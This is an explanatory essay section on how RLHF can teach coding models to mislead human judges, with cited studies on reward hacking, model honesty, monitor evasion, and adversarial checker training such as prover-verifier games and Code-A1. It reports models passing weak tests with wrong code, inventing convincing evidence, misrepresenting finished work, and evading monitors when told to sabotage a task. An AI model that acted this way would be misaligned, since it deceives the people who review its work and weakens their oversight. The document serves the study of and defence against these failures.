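When people judge the code, training can also teach a model to write incorrect programs that they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human approval or a prediction of it. The researchers had too few human ratings of code to train a model to predict approval, so they instead rewarded the coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs with two or three simple tests.

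Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The model's training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many programs were correct. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

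Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterward some passed all of the student's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

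"Persuasion" may be too strong a word for this result, because the model learned to pass simple tests, and people who rely on simple tests then approved its programs. On a reading-comprehension task, however, the model had to argue for its answer, and training it on a reward based on human judgments raised false acceptances from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

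The programming result is statistically weaker than it looks from those percentages. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but the p-value for that comparison was 0.049. But a control experiment supports the explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was correct more often, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

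Newer models are more honest than earlier ones in some tests and less honest in others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished tasks less often than earlier models, but is less honest when a prompt pressures it to state something false. These tests measure what models report about their work, not how often people approve their incorrect code, so the effect Wen and colleagues found could persist even as models' reports become more honest.

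Newer models may also be harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. Of the models Anthropic has tested, Mythos 5.1 was among the best at carrying out a hidden task undetected.

### Training the checker as well

A fixed checker can't adapt when a model learns its weaknesses. In a *prover-verifier game*, both models train. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier learns to separate correct ones from wrong ones. In one version, the prover must sometimes write a wrong solution that the verifier will accept. If the verifier accepts the special-cased leap-year program, that program becomes a training example, and the verifier might learn to try 2028. The prover then needs a subtler mistake. The labels for correct and wrong solutions must come from something more reliable than the verifier, such as a thorough set of tests, or the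 two models could end up agreeing on wrong answers.

*Code-A1* (2026) rewards one model for writing code that passes more tests and another for writing tests that expose more defects. It uses two models because a single model that writes both can give itself trivial tests. Hiding the code from the model when it writes tests prevents this, but the tests are then generic and miss bugs specific to that program. A separate test writer can read the code and target its weak points. Its reward also depends on whether its tests are valid, since a wrong test could make correct code appear defective.

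The Qwen2.5-Coder models trained in Code-A1 wrote code as well as or better than models trained with human-written tests. This suggests that adversarial tests can save human effort, but the comparison doesn't measure how well those tests would resist a much stronger code writer.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prevents trivial tests through the reward:

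reward for a test = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability that the test is right, a is the probability that wrong code passes a right test, and b is the probability that wrong code passes a wrong test. If p is 0.8, a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the reward is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.46. A trivial test that all code passes is always right, but its reward is 0 because a is 1. The method estimates these probabilities using trusted tests that separate correct programs from wrong ones.

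*ATGen* (2025) trains the test writer on harder bugs by finding programs that pass the current tests but are still wrong. It avoids simply telling a model to insert bugs, because artificial bugs may teach the test writer to spot the wrong things. Mohsin and colleagues' results support that concern, since their trained tests caught artificial bugs better than real ones.

*ACE* (2026) needs no correct answers. One model alternates between writing programs and writing test inputs, then trains on programs selected by how they behave on those inputs. This makes training data easier to obtain, but like voting, it probably can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

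Researchers train critics, which are models that judge code, in similar ways. *RM -RF* (2026) describes CTRL, which trains critics with reinforcement learning. A critic can also learn to game its reward. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its reviews, so a convincing report of a nonexistent bug could earn a high score.

Many of the verifiers in earlier experiments have never faced a code writer that trained against them:

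| Checker | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| R2E-Gym's tests and trajectory scorer | Choosing among finished candidates |
| Zainullina and colleagues' value model | Guiding attempts and choosing among them |
| Arbiter | Trained to break programs, then used only to choose among them |
| Debate and adversarial review | Judging or revising the work of finished models |
| SWE-RM | Both choosing candidates and training a code writer |
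| Wen and colleagues' two simple tests | Training a code writer |
| Code-A1's test writer | Training a code writer, with the checker training too |
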